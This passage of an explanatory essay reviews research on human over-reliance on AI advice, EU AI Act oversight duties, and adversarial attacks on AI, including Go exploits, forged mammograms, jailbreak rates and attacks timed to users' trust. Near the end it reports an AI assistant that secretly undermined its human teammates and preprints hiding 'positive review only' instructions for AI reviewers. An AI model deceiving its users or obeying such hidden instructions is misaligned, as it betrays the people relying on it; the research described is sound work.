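Users of general-purpose language models have to judge the AI's competence at far more kinds of task. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. Some of the revisions were mistaken. For example, people who saw a model work out an economic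 quantity correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which Llama-2 got wrong.

A stronger model can be less accurate on the work people give it, because they may trust it with tasks it can't do. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. B is at least as good as A on every question. A user who has tried both gives A only arithmetic but is impressed enough by B to give it all three subjects. If the subjects are equally common, A answers all its questions correctly and B answers two-thirds of its questions correctly. Whether the user is worse off with B depends on how much harm the wrong answers do, since B also gives twice as many right ones.

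Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models. They trained a small program to predict people's estimates and scored each model by how well the predictions matched its actual successes and failures. To represent more harmful mistakes, they gave more weight to the questions a model got wrong. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right one does good, a user should rely on the model only when her confidence in the answer is at least α/(1 + α). At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored best (0.569) and Alpaca, the weakest model, scored worst (0.466). At 99%, Alpaca scored best (0.392) and GPT-4 scored worst (0.379).

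The reversal is too small to show that a stronger model is much more dangerous. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, which means that predicted confidence on those questions averaged roughly 60% for every model. People could apparently foresee GPT-4's failures no better than Alpaca's. The estimates are also based on a program's predictions of what people would think after seeing one answer, and a regular user sees many more.

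People respond to the number of errors they see, but in one experiment they responded weakly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five, either all among the simplest or all among the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If they were indifferent to risk, they expected the tool to succeed 54%, 48% and 42% of the time, though it had succeeded on 90%, 70% and 50% of the demonstrations. This suggests that they underestimated the tool, although they may also have doubted their own ability to write its instructions.

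The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but the bids differed by only about a cent, which could be chance. They did not report whether people bid less on the kinds of diagram where the tool had failed, which would test more directly whether people know where the tool is unreliable.

### Cases outside the training range

Liu and colleagues tested whether people handle an AI's advice better on cases unlike its training data. They trained one model to predict whether a defendant released before trial would break the terms of release, and another to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They trained both only on defendants older than about 25. A third model, trained only on longer online biographies, predicted people's professions from their biographies. They recruited 1,296 people online for each task, and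 each person judged ten cases from inside the model's training range and ten from outside it. The table compares the AI with participants who worked alone.

| Task | AI, inside range | People, inside range | AI, outside range | People, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

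The AI lost nearly all its advantage on young defendants, who were outside its training range, because its accuracy fell much further than people's. People helped by the AI were always less accurate than the AI alone on cases inside the training range. On cases outside it, they came closer to the AI's accuracy but never significantly exceeded it.

On the first task, people agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often outside the training range than inside it. The same was true of participants who never saw the AI's answers, so the difference mainly shows that people's own judgments about young defendants matched the AI's errors less often. It is not good evidence that people sensed the AI's weakness. The pattern was weaker on the reoffending task. On the professions task, people who saw the AI's answers agreed with its mistakes about as often outside the range as inside, and they agreed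 with its answers overall slightly more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that the shorter biographies left people less sure of their own judgment.

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chiang and Yin (2021) found people relied on a model more for cases outside its training distribution, where it was less accurate. This would make sense if those cases were also hard for people, because people who feel unsure have more reason to take advice. But they can't judge from their own uncertainty whether the model is any better.

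Professionals can also fail to notice when a task is outside an AI's competence. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. Some of them worked on a business case chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Solving it required combining a spreadsheet with details from interview notes. About 84% of those who worked without AI reached the right recommendation, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. A short introduction to using GPT-4 didn't improve the result.

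### Warnings and rules

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied people who adjusted an algorithm's numerical predictions. Some cases resembled the training data, and others were outliers that needed larger adjustments. People who saw a mixture adjusted both types too similarly, and their final predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those of people who saw only one type. Participants corrected the algorithm on outliers much better when they saw only outliers, so their difficulty was in telling the two types apart and changing their adjustments from case to case. A computer can sometimes identify the outliers for them.

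In a second experiment, a warning on cases with values outside the training data brought people's predictions 35% closer to the best prediction. An endorsement on ordinary cases brought them 28% closer, and using both brought them 49% closer. If the same 49% reduction in distance applied to the first experiment, people who saw both types of case would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one type.

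This sort of label is easy to produce for a model that uses a few named measurements, because the computer only has to check each one against the range in the training data. It would not have helped with the software that missed collapsed lungs, since nobody had listed the absence of a chest drain as a feature to check.

Lai and colleagues had people decide where to rely on an AI before it made any decisions. They asked 240 online workers to act as moderators using a model that detects abusive comments. The workers searched a set of comments by keyword, and some could see the model's predictions as they did so. They then chose keywords to mark the comments on which they thought the model could be trusted, and the model would act only on comments containing one of those words. These rules raised the model's precision, the share of comments it flagged that were abusive. When the model had been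 trained on comments from the same source, combining it with the keywords worked better than using either alone. When it had been trained on different data, the rules improved it, but not enough to beat the keywords alone.

The workers had no specialist training and didn't need to catch the model's mistakes one by one, but they did need to look at a sample of comments from the place where the model would be used. The rules also didn't cover comments without any of the chosen words, so someone would still have to deal with those another way.

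### Noticing one wrong answer

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, describes the best-known experiment on single errors, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

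| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm, though, because it includes the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. The radiologists also knew that their ratings would not harm any patient, and Sánchez notes that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use.

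*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* isolates the harm from AI errors better, because it compares the same readers with and without an AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so experience may not protect readers completely, but both studies suggest that it helps.

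An AI can also mislead by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors. But an omission is probably harder to notice than a false alarm, because a false alarm gives the reader something to inspect.

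People sometimes suspect that an AI is wrong and accept its advice anyway. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short patient cases, each with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, and participants learned after each case whether the advice had been right. They rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in the correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected 16.5% of the correct ones.

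So the clinicians rejected wrong advice about three times as often as right advice. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but too little to be useful for deciding when to overrule an accurate AI. At the same rates, a checker in the running example would reject 500 of the AI's 1,000 wrong answers and about 16,300 of its 99,000 right ones. Clinicians would probably reject less advice from an AI that was nearly always right, but they would then also catch fewer of its errors.

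### When the quality of advice changes

Shaoshan Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 1,074 participants to measure how much of their performance people keep when the AI is wrong. One experiment used 30 chess problems. For some players, the share of good advice fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th problem, with no change in the task. These players chose a good move 69.6% of the time over the ten problems before the fall, 20.8% over the next five, and 32.8% over the last five. Following the AI every time would have given them a score of about 20.8% on the first five problems after the fall.

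The players' first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not get noticeably worse, so the drop came from following the AI. The partial recovery shows that people can adapt to a failing adviser, but only 8% of the players analysed got back to 90% of their earlier level within those ten problems. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% would be unusually easy to detect, whereas a fall from 99% to 95% would add only one error per 25 cases, and a single user might never notice it.

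In two other experiments, people judged a case, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. In one, 244 people without special expertise judged art, and in the other, 223 professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin conditions. The AI was wrong on five cases in each set of 24. Shaoshan Liu reports how often people corrected an initial mistake after good advice and how often they kept a correct first answer after bad advice. The second column below is 100% minus the second rate, which is how often people abandoned a correct first answer after bad advice.

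| Experiment | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 30.6% | 33.4% |
| Dermatology | 10.0% | 14.9% |

If people could tell good advice from bad, the first figure should be much higher than the second, but in both experiments it was slightly lower. The comparison is rough, because the two columns cover different cases and the wrong advice may have been unusually tempting. But it suggests that bad advice reduced the dermatology professionals' accuracy less than the art group's (7 percentage points compared with 17) mainly because the professionals seldom changed their minds. In the art experiment, the people who did best when the AI was wrong also tended to do worse when it was right.

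Wrong advice does not always do much harm. In a trip-planning experiment with 258 people, accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong fell from 47.3% before the advice to 45.7% after it. People did badly on those cases mostly because they had already been wrong.

### Explanations and training

Developers often hope that users will catch more errors if the AI shows its reasons. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. Some received advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Some of them also received an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray its prediction was based on.

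Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The biased model's advice lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but that improvement was small enough to be due to chance. A clinician who studied the highlighted areas could in principle have seen that they had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but she would have had to treat the image as a reason to doubt the model.

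Liu and colleagues let people change a defendant's details and see how the AI's prediction changed. This made more people say the AI's help was useful, but it didn't make them more accurate or less likely to agree with its wrong answers. In one task, people who had done this were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their decisions, and less likely to name earlier convictions, which predicted the outcome better.

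Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a model that had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of 21 real clinical cases. They showed student and qualified radiographers its diagnosis and a heat map of the areas it had used. The feedback improved their accuracy overall, but not on the cases the model got wrong. Participants reported less trust in the AI by the end, so they had some idea that it was weak but could not say where.

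Training has not solved the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received a language model's normal suggestions on six cases, and the other half, who received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases, reasoned less accurately. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. In the logical-reasoning experiment that Shaoshan Liu reanalysed, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance to judge it better, but accuracy on questions where the AI was wrong stayed about the same.

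These results concern advice that people could check only by redoing much of the task. A doctor who learns that her judgment is unreliable still has to decide whether a particular answer is wrong, and neither a tutorial nor a heat map helped much with that decision.

### Child-welfare workers who overrode a faulty score

The strongest counter-evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect decide which reports to investigate. A computer program scores the risk that the child will later be removed from home, from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault fed the program wrong data, and the workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether the workers could recognise bad scores.

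The workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the program, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the program would have calculated with the right data. It therefore showed that the workers resisted these errors, but not that the children were safer as a result, or that the workers could tell when the program was working normally and its prediction was still wrong.

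The workers had information that many participants in the other studies lacked. They heard the caller's allegations, which the score didn't take into account, and could look up the family's records. If the program treated a family with a long history of serious reports as having none, a worker who had just read that history had good reason to distrust the score. Much as in Meehl's broken leg example, the worker knew a specific fact and could see what it implied. The doctors who outperformed APACHE-II had also examined the patients themselves.

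Feedback is unlikely to explain the workers' success, because the program predicted events up to two years ahead and a worker could rarely learn soon after a call whether a score had been right. Experience may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study, who had only the image that the supposed AI had analysed, were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Independent information isn't enough by itself either. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had each patient's history and test results, and the biased model still misled many of them. The information has to contradict the AI's answer clearly enough to outweigh the AI's record.

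No experiment has varied information, feedback and experience together, and the studies differ in their tasks, stakes and error rates. The child-welfare workers were doing their normal jobs, while most of the experiments that found failures used invented cases or had no real consequences. Workers may be more careful than volunteers when a child's safety depends on them, but they may be less careful if they handle many cases a day and the AI is nearly always right.

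### What the AI Act expects of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on people recognising both where a system is weak and when a particular answer is wrong. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for unexpected performance and interpret the output correctly. Overseers can override the output, but this helps only if they recognise a wrong answer. The article also says they should remain aware of automation bias. Legislators have delayed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems on the Act's main high-risk list.

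The evidence best supports the part about limitations. A provider can tell a hospital which patients were missing from the test data, and can build in a warning for values outside the training range, which *Warnings and Endorsements* tested. The Act's transparency rules already require instructions for use that describe a system's accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it. But a provider can't disclose a weakness it hasn't found, and to apply a disclosed one, the hospital's staff would need to know that a patient belongs to the affected group.

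The expectation that overseers will correct individual outputs has much weaker support. An overseer who knows about automation bias may still follow wrong advice, as the trained physicians did. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't require those people to have information the AI lacks or to form a view before seeing its answer.

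Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system uses faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance. There are some exceptions, including in policing and border control. The second person adds little protection if both see the system's proposed match first and are inclined to accept it. If two of the less experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment had rated the same image separately, a wrong suggestion would often have misled both.

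## Errors an attacker causes on purpose

An adversarial error happens because someone chose or altered the input to cause it, whereas nobody set out to make Waymo's cars enter closed lanes or to make the sepsis model miss patients. Premise 5 of the track-record argument, that nobody is exploiting your deference, needs a separate check because you can learn almost nothing from average accuracy about how an AI handles inputs that an attacker has picked.

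### Average risk and worst-case risk

An attacker can submit a rare input every time, so researchers distinguish an AI's average performance from its worst-case performance.

Let x be a case, y its correct answer and f(x) the AI's answer, with a loss of 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Average risk is the expected loss over cases as they come:

R_average = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

For worst-case risk, let A(x) be the set of versions of x that an attacker could submit, including x itself. The attacker picks the version x′ that gives the highest loss:

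R_worst = E[ max loss(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum taken over all x′ in A(x)

Suppose a program approves or refuses insurance claims, and each form has a six-digit reference number that has nothing to do with whether the claim is valid. The program is wrong on every form with one specific number and right on all the others. If the numbers are random, the average risk is one in a million, and a test of 1,000 forms has about a 0.1% chance of including the bad number. If claimants can choose the number, an attacker can put the bad one on every form and make the program wrong each time, so the worst-case risk is 1.

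The insurer could fix this by assigning the numbers itself, without changing the program. A(x) would then contain only x, and the worst-case risk would equal the average risk. Worst-case risk therefore depends on both the AI and who can change its inputs.

Researchers can seldom try every allowed change, so they usually estimate worst-case risk by attacking the system themselves. An attack that works on 60% of cases shows that the worst-case risk is at least 60%. A failed attack is less conclusive, because someone may find a better one.

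### Weak players that beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's output with a search through possible continuations, and it generally plays better with more search. Go seems a favourable case for the idea that high average performance protects against attack, since every opponent KataGo faced in training was trying to beat it.

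In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These attackers could see how KataGo's network evaluated any position but not its internal workings, and during a game they could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The first attacker, trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. After the researchers added a rule to KataGo that prevented this mistake, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

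They trained a second attacker against the corrected version, and it found a different weakness. The table shows its results against the original KataGo.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 search steps per move. With 10 million, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence.

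Both attackers lose to human amateurs. The second beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a loop, which lets the attacker capture such a group late in the game. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often changed only one move before it lost the group. Someone relying on that estimate would have had almost no warning.

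One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used the method to beat several other leading Go programs.

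KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. The weaknesses probably went unnoticed because the positions rarely arise unless a player is aiming for them.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from positions like those in the attack. By May 2023, the second attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search steps. But after further training against that version, the attacker won 47% of games against it when it used 4,096 steps.

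Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's continued training on attack positions. The second was nine rounds of training for an older KataGo network. In each round, they trained the network to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved network. The third was a new Go program that used a transformer, the design used in large language models. They tried this because KataGo's developer, David Wu, had suggested that the weakness might arise because each layer of KataGo's network looks at a small area of the board.

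The researchers trained new attackers against each defended program. One figure in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, their summary of the work. It shows how the attacker that won 65% of its games did when KataGo searched more.

| Defended program | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
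| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on positions from the attack that beat the December 2023 version, but a new attacker still won most games against it. Most of the successful attacks again used loops, with changes in their size and in the stones inside them. People handle all these positions easily and can teach a novice how to defend against the attack. In a new kind of attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps, but did less well when it searched more.

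The defences made attacks harder. None of the new attackers matched the original's 97.3%, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that a developer who could find attacks with less computing might train against enough of them to protect a Go program fully. But so far, someone willing to train a new attacker has been able to find a weakness that the developer missed.

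The problem appears to be smaller now. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". He says people can usually grasp the idea of a looped group from a few examples, while a neural network needs examples of many variations, and there are too many to cover. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, work on the program's blind spots continued through 2025.

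In 2026 the project released transformer networks of its own. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is an improvement on the positions players ordinarily bring to the service, but it is weak evidence of how well the networks would handle deliberate attacks, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost 78% of its games to an attacker.

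In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, also beat KataGo, without using this weakness. He won two games out of three after starting with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, but others had already beaten it with the loop attack. In Lantz's interview *go lives* (2026), the Go teacher Nate Morse credits Shin's excellent play, but adds that the organisers had turned down some of the settings that help KataGo in handicap games. Shin needed a two-stone start, whereas the expert who knew the weakness could give an earlier KataGo nine stones and still win.

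### Altered mammograms

In Go, the attacker makes the AI misjudge a position that people can read correctly. An attacker can also falsify the evidence itself, which may fool people too. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues tested this with mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021).

Researchers trained one AI model to detect cancer and others to alter images by removing or adding signs of cancer. The detection model classified 363 of 438 real test images correctly. After the researchers altered those 363, it misclassified 251 of them (69.1%). It classified 42 of the 44 cancer images as healthy after the signs were removed, and 209 of the 319 healthy images as cancerous after signs were added.

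These figures reflect how good the forgeries were as well as how weak the model was. If a tumour has been removed from an image, a radiologist who trusts the image might also report no cancer. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this, because they asked their five radiologists only whether each image was real or fake. The radiologists judged 436 images, half of them fake. They then studied 100 real images alongside altered versions and judged a new set of 440.

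| Radiologist's experience | Fakes spotted before training | Real images recognised before training | Fakes spotted after training | Real images recognised after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

Training clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years' experience. The one with 13 years spotted more fakes afterwards but recognised fewer than half of the real images as real, so much of the gain probably came from being more willing to call any image fake. The least experienced radiologist got worse at spotting fakes.

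Even the best result would be of limited use in a clinic, where fakes are presumably very rare. Among 10,000 images with one fake, a radiologist who spotted 70% of fakes and recognised 95% of real images would have a 70% chance of catching the fake and would wrongly question about 500 real images. She would also be less alert to fakes than people whose only task was to find them. But she could compare an image with the patient's earlier scans and notes, which the study left out.

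The study tested only the team's own model, on a small test set and at reduced image resolution, so the 69.1% may not apply to commercial products. The attack also requires access to the hospital's images, so, as in the insurance example, a hospital can reduce the risk by controlling who can change them. This protects both the AI and the radiologists.

### Attacks on language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers reword the requests to get an answer anyway. Researchers measure a model's robustness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that an attack gets the model to answer.

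*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a defence that trains a language model against a second model that writes attacks. The researchers tested it with three established attack methods that adapt to the model under attack. The defence cut the first method's success rate from 45.0% of requests to 7.2%, the second's from 48.8% to 10.0%, and the third's from 61.6% to 25.3%. It was aimed mainly at attacks written in readable language, which the first two methods use, and it was least effective against the third. An older defence held the third method to 23.4% but let the other two succeed about 40% of the time, so robustness to one kind of attack is a poor guide to robustness to another.

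An attack success rate is an average over the requests and attack methods that the researchers chose. A rate of 7.2% means that about one harmful request in 14 got through. An attacker can keep trying until one gets through, or find a method that wasn't in the test. As with Go, the worst-case risk is at least as high as the measured rate.

### When there is no attacker

When most people ask an AI for advice, nobody is trying to corrupt the answer. Average risk is the more relevant measure for them, and they would make more errors if they overrode an accurate AI for fear of attackers. KataGo's weakness seems to have done little harm to the people who used it to study Go between 2019 and the discovery of the attack.

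In the running example, suppose attackers control a share q of the cases and make the AI wrong on all of them, but can't fool the human, who still errs on 5%. The AI's error rate is then 0.01(1 − q) + q, so it still makes fewer errors than the human if attackers control less than about 4% of cases.

But attackers usually try to cause the errors that benefit them most. If an error on an attacked case does 50 times as much harm as any other error, whether the AI or the human makes it, the AI loses its advantage once attackers control about one case in 1,200. If attackers can also fool the human, as they might with altered mammograms, they have to control a larger share of cases before the AI loses its advantage.

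An attacker is most plausible when someone profits from a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues mention insurance fraud and the wish for favourable results in a clinical trial as motives for altering medical images. Rivals also profit from each other's mistakes. A Go player gains from an opponent's blunders, and a financial trader gains from errors made by competitors' automated systems. Wang and colleagues warn that failures like KataGo's could be disastrous in automated trading. Using an AI to decide cases can also attract attackers, because one successful method may work on all of them.

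A system is easier to attack when anyone can change its inputs. Anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign or write to a public chatbot, whereas altering a mammogram usually means breaking into a hospital's computers. Attackers also benefit from having a copy of the system to practise on. Wang and colleagues' attackers needed to see how KataGo's network evaluated positions, which is easy because anyone can download the program. Keeping a system private is only a partial defence, because people later used the loop attack against FineArt, a Go program whose code is not public.

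The work of finding an attack deters some people, but often only one of them has to do it. The second Go attacker used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training, and afterwards a person could use its method with no computing. An AI that nobody would bother to attack for one decision may therefore be worth attacking if the same method works on thousands of decisions, especially if its users are known to accept whatever it recommends.

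## How predictable deference helps an attacker

Premise 5 of the track-record argument is that nobody is exploiting the fact that you defer. Someone who profits from your mistakes has to mislead the AI and then depends on you to accept its answer. The attacker's expected gain is

G = m × f × V

where m is the chance of misleading the AI, f is the chance that the person follows the wrong answer, and V is the prize. An attack pays if G is more than it costs.

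Suppose an attack costs $300, misleads the AI half the time, and wins $1,000 if the person follows the AI's wrong answer. The expected winnings are $250 if the person follows half of the AI's wrong answers, but $500 if they always follow the AI, which makes the attack profitable. An attacker who knows that someone always follows the AI can also make plans that depend on it, such as placing a bet before a rival's software makes its mistake.

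Deferring to an AI makes attacks more common, though it doesn't make chance errors more common. A deference rule that works best when errors are due to chance can therefore work poorly against an attacker.

The value of f depends on how often the person accepts wrong answers. Someone who accepts nearly all of the AI's advice but reliably spots the false parts is a poor target. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment accepted half of the wrong recommendations, so their f was about 0.5.

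### Explanations that keep trust high

An attacker can also raise f directly, by making a wrong answer more convincing. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied an attacker who can change the explanation that comes with an AI's answer but not the answer itself. They showed 205 people 40 test questions, each with an AI's answer, and 30 of the answers were wrong. A language model had written a short explanation for every answer in a style the researchers specified, such as citing statistics or expressing sympathy. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

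| Ratings | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on the person's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |

People based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation, and in those ratings they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. People who relied on their own knowledge did much better. The most persuasive explanations for wrong answers generally sounded like an expert, with a neutral tone and citations or figures. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

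The study measured stated trust rather than decisions, and nobody lost anything by trusting a wrong answer. The average of 4.5 is also only a little above the middle of the scale, perhaps because three quarters of the answers were wrong. Li and Yin (2024) measured decisions in *Utilizing human behavior modeling to manipulate explanations in AI-assisted decision making*. They found that manipulated explanations moved people towards outcomes the researchers had chosen, and that people often noticed nothing odd about the explanations.

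### Attacks timed to the user's trust

An attacker who wants to be believed has a reason to avoid obvious errors. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that human behaviour affects which attacks are worthwhile. People who see an AI make a few conspicuous mistakes often stop relying on it, and further attacks can't influence someone who ignores the AI. The researchers call this a self-limiting loop, and describe an attack that fools only the AI as "only halfway successful". But the loop works only if users find out about the errors, because undetected errors don't reduce their trust.

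The paper works out when an attacker with a single attack should use it. Suppose the user trusts the AI at first, and abandons it for good after one attack. Over n cases, with a human error rate of e_H and an AI error rate of e_M, the expected number of errors is

- 1 + (n − 1)e_H if the attack comes on the first case
- 1 + (n − 1)e_M if it comes on the last

The researchers expect people to be more accurate than the AI, which makes the last case the better target. In the running example the AI is more accurate, so the first case is the better target. Over 100 cases, an attack on the first causes about 6 errors, compared with about 2 for an attack on the last. Most of the damage from the early attack occurs because the user stops relying on a good adviser. An attacker who cares about one valuable case would instead let the AI earn the user's trust on minor cases and attack when the valuable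 one arrives.

In a simulation with ten cases, Fan and colleagues found that two attacks did more damage than any larger number. Attacks did the most damage at the beginning and the end, because correct answers in between restored the user's trust. The simulated users followed rules the researchers had assumed, so this is not evidence about how real people behave. Such evidence is scarce. Among 9,275 papers on attacks against AI models, the researchers found nine that dealt seriously with the people using them.

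Lu, Li and colleagues ran an experiment with real users in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), but their attack aimed to make people stop trusting a good AI. They asked 225 people to identify birds in 26 pictures with help from a model that was 96% accurate in tests. The researchers altered five of the first 16 pictures so that the model named the wrong species. Some participants saw these errors on randomly chosen pictures, and others on pictures that people usually find easy.

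The model was right on all of the last ten pictures, but people who had seen it fail on easy pictures agreed with it less often. The effect was small, and the difference in reported trust could have been chance. Every participant saw five attacks, so the experiment can't show how much the attacks reduced reliance overall. It does suggest that an attacker who wants people to keep following an AI would do better to target pictures where people feel unsure of themselves than easy ones. The 2026 study is consistent with this, since people in it had high trust in wrong answers to hard questions.

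*Learning to Lie* (2026) tested an AI assistant that secretly worked against its three human teammates as they answered trivia questions together. The assistant used a model of how their trust was developing to decide how to influence the group, and it harmed the team's results.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

Attackers have already tried to exploit deference to AI in peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) identified 17 preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) with hidden instructions telling AI tools to give a positive review. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The authors hid the instructions from human readers with white text or tiny letters. A language model reads all the text in a file and can mistake part of a document for a command from its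 user.

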